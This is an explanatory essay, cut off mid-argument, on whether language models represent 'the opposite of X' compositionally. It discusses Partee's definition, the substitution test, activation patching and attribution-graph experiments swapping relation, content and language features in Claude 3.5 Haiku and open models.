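# Compositional Representation in Neural Networks: Does a Language Model Split "the Opposite of X" into a Relation and a Content?

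## What compositionality means, and what it would mean inside a language model

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of an expression is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Linguists and philosophers of language use it to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before, since knowing the words and the grammar is enough. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks, particularly large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn by predicting text, without a built-in grammar or dictionary, so we can't assume that they work out their answers from parts.

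A language model asked to complete "The opposite of small is" will answer "large". The phrase has a relation, "opposite of", and a content, "small". The model might have one part that represents the relation (the relation part) and another that represents the content (the content part), and combine them to reach "large". Or it might have stored "opposite of small" together with "large", much as English speakers know that "kick the bucket" means to die without working it out from "kick" and "bucket". The answer is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a careful account of what compositionality is and a way to look inside the model.

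Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality*, find versions of the principle in the Indian commentator Śabara, in the 4th or 5th century, and in Peter Abelard, in the 12th. Most people credit the logician Gottlob Frege with the modern idea, though some historians doubt that he believed it. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in their *Compositionality* entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, trace the form that linguists now use to Richard Montague, who saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. According to *Break It Down* (2023), the older view of neural networks was that they solve tasks by matching new inputs to learned templates, and their apparent lack of compositionality was a main argument for adding explicit symbols to AI systems.

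### Partee's formulation

The standard modern wording comes from the linguist Barbara Partee, who wrote that the meaning of a whole expression "is a function of the meanings of the parts" and of how the syntax combines them. The sentence is on page 313 of her 1995 chapter "Lexical semantics and compositionality", which Potts (2025) cites as the source in *Compositionality*, a handout for his Stanford semantics course. A nearly identical sentence circulates with the date 1984, the year of her article "Compositionality", in which she examined the limits of the principle.

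English syntax divides "the opposite of small" into "the opposite of" and "small", or more finely into its four words. Nefdt and Potts point out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that compositionality itself does not determine where to divide a phrase. The principle applies to whatever parts the syntax supplies, so a fixed string such as "a lot of" can be treated as a single unit. Words can also have parts. "Unkind" visibly divides into "un-" and "kind", while "mean", which is just as much an opposite of "kind", does not divide this way.

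The meaning of a complex expression depends on how its parts combine as well as on what they mean. "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same terms but different meanings. This counts against the view, which Pagin and Westerståhl attribute to some medieval logicians, that the meaning of a sentence is the sum of the meanings of its terms. Similarly, the teacher of Anna's mother is not usually the mother of Anna's teacher. So a model would need to represent which part applies to which, in addition to the relation and the content.

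"Is a function of" has its mathematical sense here. A function pairs each input with exactly one output, as addition pairs 2 and 3 with 5. Pagin and Westerståhl write the requirement like this:

μ(α(u₁, …, uₙ)) = r_α(μ(u₁), …, μ(uₙ))

Here μ gives the meaning of an expression, α is a rule of syntax that builds a phrase out of the pieces u₁ to uₙ, and r_α is the operation on meanings that goes with that rule. For the phrase in question,

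μ(the opposite of small) = r(μ(the opposite of), μ(small)).

The right-hand side includes nothing about the speaker, the previous sentence or the sound of the word "small". Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, observes that everyone reads the principle as if it ended with "and nothing else".

In another respect the requirement is very weak, because the function can be arbitrary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives an example. Suppose "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" that the skunk eats. Nothing connects these meanings, but the list itself is a function from each sentence's parts and syntax to its meaning. A list of a thousand words with their opposites is a function too. Szabó distinguishes between the claim that *there is* a function from the meanings of the parts to the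 meaning of the whole and the claim that the parts *determine* the whole. He thinks the textbook version, which requires only the function, is unreasonably weak. A language model that had stored every answer would satisfy a literal reading of Partee's sentence just as well as one that combined a relation part with a content part.

Partee knew that the sentence was loose, and wrote in the 1984 article (p. 281) that one can make the principle precise "only in conjunction with an explicit theory of meaning and of syntax". Groenendijk and Stokhof (2005), in *Why compositionality?*, quote the passage and her reason for it: with enough freedom in the syntax and rich enough meanings, one can undoubtedly describe any natural language compositionally. (There are formal proofs of a related result, that one can recast any semantics in compositional form.) Groenendijk and Stokhof conclude that, until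 someone supplies independent constraints, compositionality is a decision about how to do semantics and not a hypothesis that evidence could refute. Szabó is less worried, replying that people disagree about meaning and structure but know enough about both to recognise a hard case.

His reply works better for English than for a neural network. Linguists have tests for whether a string of words is a constituent, and speakers have intuitions about what sentences mean. A network consists of millions of unlabeled numbers. Before asking whether it represents "the opposite of small" compositionally, researchers have to define what would count as a part inside the network and as that part's meaning.

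### The substitution test

A second, easier-to-use way to state the principle is that replacing a word in an expression with a synonym should not change the meaning of the whole. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, if "sweats" and "perspires" mean the same, then "Sally sweats" and "Sally perspires" must also mean the same.

Pagin and Westerståhl show that the substitution test and the function definition are equivalent if every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. If a function determines the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts, swapping synonyms leaves the function's input unchanged, so its output is unchanged too. Conversely, if swapping synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole, one can construct the function. Its value for a given combination of part-meanings is the meaning of any phrase whose parts have those meanings. The substitution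 test guarantees that every such phrase gives the same value.

The test covers only swaps that leave a meaningful expression. "Likely" and "probable" are close in meaning, but replacing "likely" with "probable" in "The Spurs are likely to win" produces an ungrammatical sentence, so this swap is not evidence about how meanings combine. A language with no synonyms passes automatically because there is nothing to swap, so a pass is informative only where real synonyms exist.

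### Antonyms are partly about words

Antonyms are a somewhat difficult case for the test. "Big" and "large" mean nearly the same thing, but English speakers tend to pair "big" with "little" and "large" with "small". So replacing "big" with "large" in "the opposite of big" may well change the word that comes to mind.

One could reply that "big" and "large" are not synonyms, since a big sister is not a large sister, and that the test therefore doesn't apply. One could also reply that "little" and "small" are near-synonyms, so replacing "big" with "large" changes the word for the opposite but not its meaning. In that case, a person or a model could apply "opposite" to a meaning, arrive at the idea of small size, and then pick a word for it.

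The remaining possibility is that "opposite of" works partly on the word itself. Pagin and Westerståhl describe a semantics of this kind, in which the operation takes both the parts and their meanings as inputs. For "the opposite of big", the inputs would include the string "big" and its meaning. Replacing a word with a synonym can then change the result, so the semantics may no longer be compositional.

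For at least some pairs, the opposite seems to depend on the word as well as its meaning. *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (Hénot-Mortier, 2024) uses 107 pairs of English antonyms to test language models, and pairs "kind" with both "mean" and "unkind". The meaning of "kind" doesn't determine which of the two is its opposite. "Unkind" exists because English allows "un-" before "kind", though not before "small". So if a model treats "big" and "large" differently when it forms opposites, the difference may reflect a fact about English that the model has learned correctly, rather than the lack of a general part for the relation.

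"Old" raises a different difficulty. The opposite of an old car is a new one, and the opposite of an old dog is a young one. Yet "old" does not feel like two words, as "crane" does when it means a bird or a machine. For words like "crane", the usual answer, as Potts presents it, is that semantics assigns a meaning to each reading, and choosing a reading is a separate matter of how people use language. Lee (2012), in *Compositionality Reconsidered*, reports a suggestion of Partee's that suits "old" better. "Flat" means something different in "flat tire", "flat beer" and "flat note", but Partee argued that it can still have a single meaning that works by cases, with one result for a tire, another for a drink, and so on. "Old" might likewise have a single meaning with one clause for living things and another for artefacts, each with its own opposite. "The opposite of old" contains no noun to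 settle which clause applies, so "new" and "young" are both correct, and an experiment that accepts only one will wrongly count the other as a mistake.

Linguists have also found asymmetries between the two words in an antonym pair, which Hénot-Mortier describes. "How tall is John?" leaves his height open, while "How short is John?" suggests that he is short. "He is not tall" suggests that he is fairly short, but "He is not short" only weakly suggests that he is tall. So taking the opposite of a word can't be quite as simple as flipping a sign.

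It is also unclear how a language model represents antonyms. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) names the linguist J. R. Firth's distributional semantics as a key ancestor of the statistical methods behind today's models. This approach infers a word's meaning from the words that appear near it, and antonyms appear near much the same words. For example, soup can be hot or cold, and people can be tall or short. The word patterns a model learns from are therefore similar for "hot" and "cold" in almost every respect except the one that makes them opposites.

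Hénot-Mortier tested whether four models from 2018 and 2019 (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) reproduce the asymmetry under negation. She compared the probabilities each model assigned to sentence pairs such as "He is not tall. She too is short" and "He is not short. She too is tall". People find the version with "not short" odder, and every model except RoBERTa also assigned it a lower probability. But word frequency could account for part of this effect, and the models failed more basic expectations about how negation reverses an adjective, so she doubted that they encode antonymy as an abstract concept. These models are small by present standards, and her conclusion doesn't carry over to current ones, but current models can also show the right pattern in their outputs for a reason that has little to do with the relation under study.

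Her paper also contains a small calculation that bears on what a relation part could be. Models represent words as vectors, that is, lists of numbers, and a common way to get a vector for a phrase is to average the vectors of its words. Suppose the average for "not tall" is to land on "short". Then

(not + tall) / 2 ≈ short, so not ≈ 2 · short − tall.

By the same reasoning, the vector for "not" in "not short" has to be about 2 · tall − short. The two versions of "not" differ by a large gap, 3 · (short − tall), so if a model combines vectors by averaging, "not" cannot have one stable vector and still reverse adjectives. The models she tested did not satisfy this constraint. Either the relation changes drastically with each adjective, or a model that handles reversal well combines vectors in some other way.

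### Process, state and outcome

A stored list satisfies Partee's definition, so the definition alone cannot capture what people want to know about language models. The philosopher Ryan Nefdt drew a distinction that does capture it in a 2020 article on compositionality in machines, and Potts illustrates this distinction with everyday phrases.

*Process compositionality* means that whoever processes the expression breaks it into parts and combines them. Potts takes a phrase like "every linguist" to work this way for English speakers. *State compositionality* means that the expression can be analysed compositionally, whether or not anyone processes it that way. His example is "a lot of", because a semanticist could find a compositional analysis of it, though a contrived one. *Outcome compositionality* means that behaviour looks compositional from the outside. "Better late than never" may be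 like this for people who know it by heart.

For "the opposite of small", state compositionality takes almost no work to establish, because English grammar already divides the phrase into "the opposite of" and "small". A model shows outcome compositionality if it gives the right answers across many relations and many words, which anyone can check by asking it. The dispute is over process compositionality, which holds if the model forms a relation part and a content part and uses both to reach the answer.

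A model that had stored enough pairs of opposites could answer correctly for all of them without splitting the phrase into a relation and a content. A model that does form and combine the two parts could still print the wrong word, because it represented the content of a rare adjective poorly or because a later step went wrong. The accuracy of a model's answers therefore doesn't settle whether it uses a compositional process.

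Nefdt and Potts, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lean towards the optimistic view that language models at least sometimes arrive at process compositional analyses, and suggest this may be why the models can handle new expressions. Potts also remarks that people who have memorised a phrase can still fall back on taking it apart, and the same may be true of models. A model might have stored the opposite of "hot", which is common in its training data, and still work out the opposite of "taciturn".

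Why would a network learn separate parts at all? The usual reason is economy, and a count makes it vivid. Imagine a model that handles 3 relations (opposite, synonym and comparative form, say) for 1,000 words in 3 languages. With separate parts it needs one for each relation, one for each word's meaning and one for each language:

3 + 1,000 + 3 = 1,006 parts.

If it stores every combination instead, it needs

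3 × 1,000 × 3 = 9,000 entries.

The gap widens with every addition. A fourth relation costs one more part in the first arrangement and 3,000 more entries in the second.

The count slightly overstates the saving from separate parts, because it leaves out the machinery that combines them and the vocabulary of each language, which both arrangements need. It also assumes that the content part for "small" includes its position on a scale with "large" at the other end. A general rule for "opposite" can then move "size, low end" to the high end. If the content part is only a label, the model must store the pairing anyway, and most of the saving disappears. Even the full 9,000 entries would take up little of a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Economy is therefore a reason to expect separate parts, but finding out whether they exist requires examining the model's internals.

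### What is inside a language model

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer. Hénot-Mortier describes a common procedure that starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into one, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A common word such as "small" typically ends up as one token. "Unkind" may be split into "un" and "kind", which happens to match its meaning, but the procedure chooses merges by frequency, so it can also split a word at a point unrelated to its meaning.

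The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, often dozens of them. The vector that runs along each token's position from the bottom of the stack to the top is the *residual stream*. A layer does not replace this vector. It reads it, computes something, and adds the result, so that

new vector = old vector + what the layer computed.

An early layer's output therefore stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For "The opposite of small is", the token "large" should be among the most probable.

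Each layer contains two kinds of component. The first kind, *attention heads*, move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a query vector, and it computes a key vector and a value vector for every position it can draw on. It scores each key against the query by taking their dot product (multiplying them number by number and adding up the products), then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Its output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. For example, a head at the final "is" might put most of its weight on "small" and copy information about size. A layer has many heads side by side, and each can pick up a different kind of connection.

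Models in the GPT family process text from left to right, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Nothing at the token "opposite" can depend on "small", which comes later. The model can first combine the relation and the content at "small" or a later token, and it needs an attention head to do so.

The other component is the *MLP*, short for multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function such as setting negative values to zero, multiplies by a second table, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP could store a specific pair, writing "large" whenever the traces of "opposite" and "small" appear together, or it could carry out a general step that combines any relation with any word, and we cannot tell which from its design.

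Researchers describe the contents of these vectors in terms of *features*. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something a person can name, such as French text, or smallness. In the simplest case a feature is a *linear direction*: a fixed vector d, where the dot product of d with the residual stream shows how strongly the feature is present. One residual stream can contain many directions at once, roughly as

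residual stream ≈ a · d(opposite) + b · d(small) + everything else.

In this sense, the relation and the content could be separate even though they occupy the same list of numbers. If the two directions overlap little, changing a leaves b nearly unchanged. *Break It Down* uses a similar idea of separateness, in which a system represents the phrase "blue circle" compositionally if it can entertain "blue" independently of "circle" and vice versa.

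To find out whether such a direction exists, researchers often train a *probe*, which is a small classifier, usually a linear one. They run the model on many prompts, some for opposites and some for synonyms, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. They then train the probe to predict from the recorded vector which relation the prompt was for. If the probe succeeds on prompts it was not trained on, the residual stream at that layer and position contains information about the relation.

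A probe cannot show that the model uses the information it detects. The residual stream carries a lot of information that has no effect on the answer. For example, a probe might detect whether the prompt began with a capital letter, even though the model would give "large" as the opposite of "small" either way. The probe is also trained, and it may learn to pick out a pattern that no later component of the model responds to. Because it works on activations recorded from a finished run, it cannot show what the model would have done if the information had been different.

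Researchers can make that missing comparison with an *intervention*, which means changing the model's internal activity while it is running and observing the output. For example, they might remove the direction for "opposite" from the residual stream. If the model then stops giving opposites but keeps its other abilities, its ability to give opposites depended on that direction.

The most common intervention here is *activation patching*, which replaces activity in one run with activity recorded in another. Suppose a model completes "The opposite of small is" with "large" and "The opposite of hot is" with "cold". The researcher records the activity at some layer over the word "hot", then runs the "small" prompt again with that activity replacing the model's own activity over "small". If the answer changes from "large" to "cold", the model was using the activity there to determine which word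 to reverse, and it still produced an opposite. The researcher can also test the relation by patching in activity from a prompt that asks for a synonym of "small". If the answer changes from "large" to "little", the patch has changed the relation but not the content.

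## The view that models hold the relation and the content separately

Some researchers think that language models hold the relation and the content as separate parts and combine them to reach an answer. The best evidence for this view comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then replaced the model's internal activity that stood for the relation, the content or the language. Each time, the answer changed in that respect and stayed the same in the other two.

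### Building an attribution graph

Activation patching often copies a whole vector from one run to another, and a single token's vector can carry the relation, the language and much else. To exchange only the relation, the researchers first had to find the activity that represented it. Individual MLP neurons are poorly suited to this because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This may be because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

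Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate Claude's MLPs. At each layer it takes the vector h that the MLP reads and computes a long list z of feature activations:

z = f(W · h + b)

W and b are numbers learned in training, and f is a simple function that prevents negative activations. The transcoder then uses z to reconstruct what the MLPs at that layer and every later layer add to the residual stream. Its training favours accurate reconstructions and penalises having many features active at once, so only a few features are active on each token, and these often respond to something a person can name. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

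Replacing the MLP neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*, which approximates Claude. For each prompt, the researchers add *error nodes* equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs' output. They also copy the attention patterns (the weights that determine which positions each attention head draws on) from Claude's run and hold them fixed.

Holding the attention patterns and a few other steps fixed makes the arithmetic much simpler. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, explain that the input to each feature then becomes a plain sum of contributions from the tokens, the error nodes and earlier features. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". With made-up numbers, the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin"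 might be

10 = 5 (from "Texas" features) + 3 (from "say a capital" features) + 2 (from error nodes).

An attribution graph shows each active feature as a node and each contribution as a weighted arrow. The full graph is too dense to read, so researchers prune the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. In their example code, Hanna and colleagues keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence and enough arrows to account for 95%. Researchers then read samples of the text on which each remaining feature is active and label the feature. They group features with similar meanings and roles by hand, for example into a "Texas" group.

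The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the interventions' effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

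Part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their procedure holds activity in the layers before a chosen point at preset values, so they treat the change in the model's answer as the most important test. They also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

### The circuit for "the opposite of small"

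The English prompt asks for the opposite of "small" and ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be the answer. The French and Chinese prompts ask the same about "petit" and "小". Lindsey and colleagues found much the same circuit for all three.

On the token for "small", features in the early layers represent the word's connection with size. On the final token, features in the middle layers become active when the model is about to give the opposite of a recent adjective. Together, the size and antonym features activate "say large" features, which promote words for large size in several languages. The antonym features seem to act mainly by changing attention patterns, an effect the graph cannot trace because it holds those patterns fixed.

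Another group of features tracks the language. These are also on the final token, but in the first few layers. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, for example, and others to the beginning of a French document. These features activate output features specific to French, so the model expresses the idea of large size with a French word.

Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an *operation* (antonym), an *operand* (small) and a language. The operation is the relation and the operand is the content.

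The relation part does not depend on the spelling of the English word "opposite". The French word "contraire" takes up more than one token. The model first joins these tokens, then activates abstract features that it also uses for other languages.

The three prompts activate mostly the same multilingual features, but the features that matter most to the answer vary a good deal from one language to another. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active on a prompt and still have too little influence to be kept in the pruned graph.

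### The three swaps

To get a substitute for the relation, the researchers ran an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". They found a group of synonym features in the middle layers on the final token, at the same depth as the antonym features. They then suppressed the antonym features in the three original prompts and switched on the synonym features. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, although the synonym features came from an English prompt.

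The "say large" features also became less active. The features for "small" did not change, but the model's design guarantees this, since nothing at the final token can affect an earlier one. The model's answer is more informative, because if the synonym features had only disrupted the search for an opposite, the model could have produced almost anything. Instead it gave a synonym of "small", combining the new relation with the old content.

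The researchers set the substituted synonym features to 6 times their activation in the synonym prompt, a strength they describe as unnatural, and the answer began to change only at about 4 times. Critics of the view doubt that such a strong intervention shows how the model normally works. Still, the threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the same mechanism responds to the substituted features in each.

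The antonym and synonym features respond to partly similar patterns in the residual stream, perhaps because both relations call for a single word related to a recent adjective. Each feature has a vector that determines which patterns activate it, and every antonym vector has a positive dot product with every synonym vector. The antonym vectors are therefore not the negatives of the synonym vectors, which fits the linguistic evidence that taking an opposite is more than flipping a sign.

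**From "small" to "hot".** To change the content, the researchers used an English prompt with "hot" in place of "small". They found early features for heat on the "hot" token, which correspond to the size features on "small". They then replaced the size features with the heat features on the tokens for "small", "petit" and "小", and the model gave an antonym of "hot" in the language of each prompt.

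Many of the features on "small" and "hot" seem to respond only to those words. The researchers instead chose the size and heat features because, according to the graphs, they had the most influence on the answer. In these prompts, then, the content that determines the opposite seems closer to a meaning than to a word. If "opposite of" worked only on the English word "hot", features taken from an English prompt would be of little use for finding a Chinese antonym.

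For the last swap, the researchers collected each prompt's language features from the first few layers at the final token, then replaced one language's set with another's. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

This swap bears on whether antonyms are partly about words, but not directly on the relation or the content, because a phrase such as "the opposite of small" doesn't mention a language. The researchers could change the word chosen without changing the idea of large size, which suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of a meaning before it selects a word.

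### Features shared across languages

A circuit for one adjective could be a special case. Lindsey and colleagues also measured how many features a text shares with its translation. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, along with French and Chinese translations that Claude had produced, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages they computed

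overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version.

If each version activates 100 features and the two share 50, the overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or about 33%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, since some features are active on almost any text.

Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were much more widely shared across languages. One would expect this pattern if the model does most of its computation on meanings in the middle layers, because the early layers have to interpret particular words and the last layers have to produce them.

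The overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that multilingual features make up a larger share of the representations in larger models, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend.

Anthropic's researchers later noticed that the overlap also increases with the length of the text, and worried that irrelevant activity might be inflating it. They tested this in preliminary work reported in *Circuits Updates* (2025), comparing only the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then only the last sentences, which are the same length on average. The last sentences overlapped more, but for unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. If irrelevant activity were responsible, the position of the sentence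 should have made no difference in either case. The researchers think the model builds up a richer understanding as it reads, which would also make shared features harder to find in very short prompts, like the ones about "small".

#### English as the default

Shared features could simply be English features. The model would then translate a French question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. Earlier studies found some support for this, including signs that the middle layers of some models favour English words before the final layers produce a word in the right language.

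Lindsey and colleagues take an intermediate position. They think the features in Claude's middle layers are multilingual, but that English is the default for output. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on "large" or "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model relies more on features specific to that language. The model also promotes the English word "large" indirectly, because features that respond to an English quotation mark suppress other features that would have held it back.

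In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to test whether the shared features depend on English. They used text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the share of English from 90% down to 20%, where all five languages had equal shares. They also trained a model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

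For each feature they counted how many text samples activated it in each language and turned the counts into proportions p. They then computed the entropy of these proportions,

H = −Σ p · log p,

and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is active equally often in all five scores 1, and one divided evenly between two languages scores about 0.43.

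In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern was the same whether English made up most of the training data or none of it, so models can develop a shared middle stage without English. The off-the-shelf model Llama 3.2 1B also showed this pattern. A 4-layer model did not, perhaps because it was too shallow. English still has some influence, because the features specific to other languages overlapped more with English features as English's share of the training data increased (from 77% to 84%).

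As with antonyms, part of the computation a model uses for subject-verb agreement in English also works in Spanish. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) examined this agreement in the open model Gemma 2B. One attention head outputs a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural, and a few neurons in the last layers respond to it. The researchers found the direction of this signal using English sentences, and they could flip a Spanish verb between singular and plural by changing the model's activity along that direction.

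### Replications on open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat the antonym experiment on it, but they can apply the same method to models with downloadable weights. Anthropic released tools for this two months after the study. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), mentions early work on multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

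Researchers at several laboratories have since used the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to a mechanism that earlier work had explained, the way the small model GPT-2 handles "greater than". In a joint post from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that the replications have reproduced many of the original findings, with some pieces missing or impossible to interpret. They also warn that each graph covers a single prompt. One graph can show how a model got from "small" to "large" in that prompt, but finding a general rule for opposites requires comparing many.

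Two of the published replications resemble the antonym swaps. Hanna and colleagues repeated the exchange of Texas for California in Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and raised those of the "California" features to 10 times their original values. Before the change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. Afterwards, its top answer was "Sacramento", at 30%, and "Austin" had fallen to 9%. The exchange changes the content and preserves the relation "capital of", much like the exchange of "small" for "hot".

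Their other case study was about language. Given the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", the model normally continues in Spanish with the word for basketball. When the researchers reversed the activity of the Spanish features, it still wrote about basketball, but in English. They only turned Spanish off, whereas the Claude experiment replaced one language with another. They did not exchange an antonym for a synonym in either case study.

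Harrasse and colleagues exchanged languages in the models they trained by turning off one language's features in the late layers and adding another's, taken from a translated prompt. Words in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but getting exactly the right word usually required further adjustments. Claude's language features were in the first few layers, which is compatible with this result because Harrasse and colleagues found that the late features get their information from early ones.

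Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether these results depend on the transcoder. They traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own neurons, which avoids a replacement network and its errors. For the Dallas prompt, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups Anthropic found in Claude. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.

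They then tested one of the "say a capital" neurons on 50 questions about state capitals. Changing this neuron alone switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. That is an intervention on something like a relation. The Dallas circuit had six neurons for "capital" and four for "say a capital", so the relation was spread across several neurons. In Claude, too, the relation part was a group of features.

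#### An attempt to exchange antonym for synonym

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried exchanging relations directly in Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They took features from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct the residual stream itself. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together over a prompt, and discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. This left groups of linked features, and they looked for groups that represented a particular content or relation.

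For example, they asked the model for the capital of China. Exchanging the "China" group for the "Nigeria" group changed the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja". Exchanging "capital" for "language" changed it to "Chinese", and making both changes together produced "English", the official language of Nigeria. They tested each kind of exchange on facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words, and changes to 8 verbs. They counted an exchange as a success if the model gave the answer that matched the new parts.

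| Task | Exchanging the content | Exchanging the relation | Exchanging both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries strongly support the view. They cover many pairs, and the last column goes beyond the Claude experiment, in which the researchers changed one part at a time. The position of the groups also agrees with Anthropic's findings. Most content groups began in the first layer, while relation groups were concentrated in later layers.

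The results were different for verbs, whose tasks include antonym and synonym. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing another relation with either of these never worked. When the researchers kept "antonym" as the relation and replaced the verb, which is the content, they succeeded 45% of the time.

Deng and colleagues suggest that this is unsurprising, because synonyms and antonyms rarely have a single correct answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since a verb usually has only one past tense form, and exchanging relations to produce it also failed every time. Deng and colleagues also suggest that attention heads may represent such relations better than the features they used, citing earlier work in which vectors from attention heads captured both antonyms and the past tense.

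This failure is weaker evidence against the view than it may appear. Gemma 2 2B answered all of the original verb questions correctly, so it can find antonyms by some means, and the method may have missed the features responsible. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) gives some reason to think that the information is present in open models. It trained linear probes to detect the relation between two words. The probes could pick out antonyms even in small models, and in Llama they were almost perfect. But detecting information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, so this result does not replace a successful swap.

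So far, replacing antonym features with synonym features has worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku and failed in Gemma 2 2B. The two experiments differ in the model, the type of feature and the words, as Anthropic used an adjective and Deng and colleagues used verbs. It would help to repeat Anthropic's procedure on a larger open model. This could be done with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, whose PyPI page lists ready-made transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters.

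### From exchangeable parts to compositionality

Holders of this view think that the swaps rule out the simplest form of memorisation, in which Claude stores "opposite of small" and its answer as a single unit, as English speakers store "kick the bucket". Replacing "kick" with "tip" does not produce a new idiom with a related meaning, because the idiom's meaning does not come from its separate words. Likewise, if Claude stored the phrase this way, disturbing part of the unit should produce the old answer or an unrelated word. It should not reliably produce a synonym of "small", because nothing in the unit represents "small" separately from its opposite.

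The case is stronger because features from English prompts also work in the other languages. Synonym features from an English prompt produce the right French word, and English heat features produce the right Chinese one. These results are much easier to explain if the three languages share a relation part and a content part. If the model had instead memorised the opposite of "petit" from French text and the opposite of "小" from Chinese text, there would be no reason for the English features to produce the right words.

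The swaps also match the formal definition of compositionality. The model's answer can be written as r(antonym, small). The first swap changes this to r(synonym, small) and the second to r(antonym, hot), and each time the model gives the answer for the new pair. A stored list would also fit the definition, but the swaps add evidence of how the model produces its answer, because they change the answer by changing activity the model is using at the time.

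Researchers can replace the relation with another, and the model then applies the new relation to the same content. Holders of this view think this is enough to make the relation a part in the sense compositionality requires.

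## The view that separable features are not yet constituents

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists can accept the results of the antonym swaps and still doubt that the model has constituents. In "the opposite of small", "small" is a constituent because it has a place in a larger structure that determines what "opposite" applies to. The swaps involved one relation and one content, which can combine in only one sensible way, so they couldn't test whether the model represents how the two combine or only that both are present.

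The objection dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* criticised connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a network of simple connected units. The paper was about human minds, but much of its argument carries over to language models because they are also networks of connected units, though far larger ones.

### The argument from systematicity

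Fodor and Pylyshyn compare connectionism with what they call Classical theories, which describe the mind as a system that manipulates symbols. Both sides agree that the mind has states that represent things. Fodor and Pylyshyn read connectionists as holding that these states are related only causally, with activity in one node raising or lowering activity in another. Classical theorists add that one representation can be part of another, and that mental processes respond to this structure.

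Suppose two machines can infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. Its symbol for "A and B" contains its symbol for A, so a single rule covers every case. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and changing the labels would not affect how the machine runs.

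The argument against connectionism then has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
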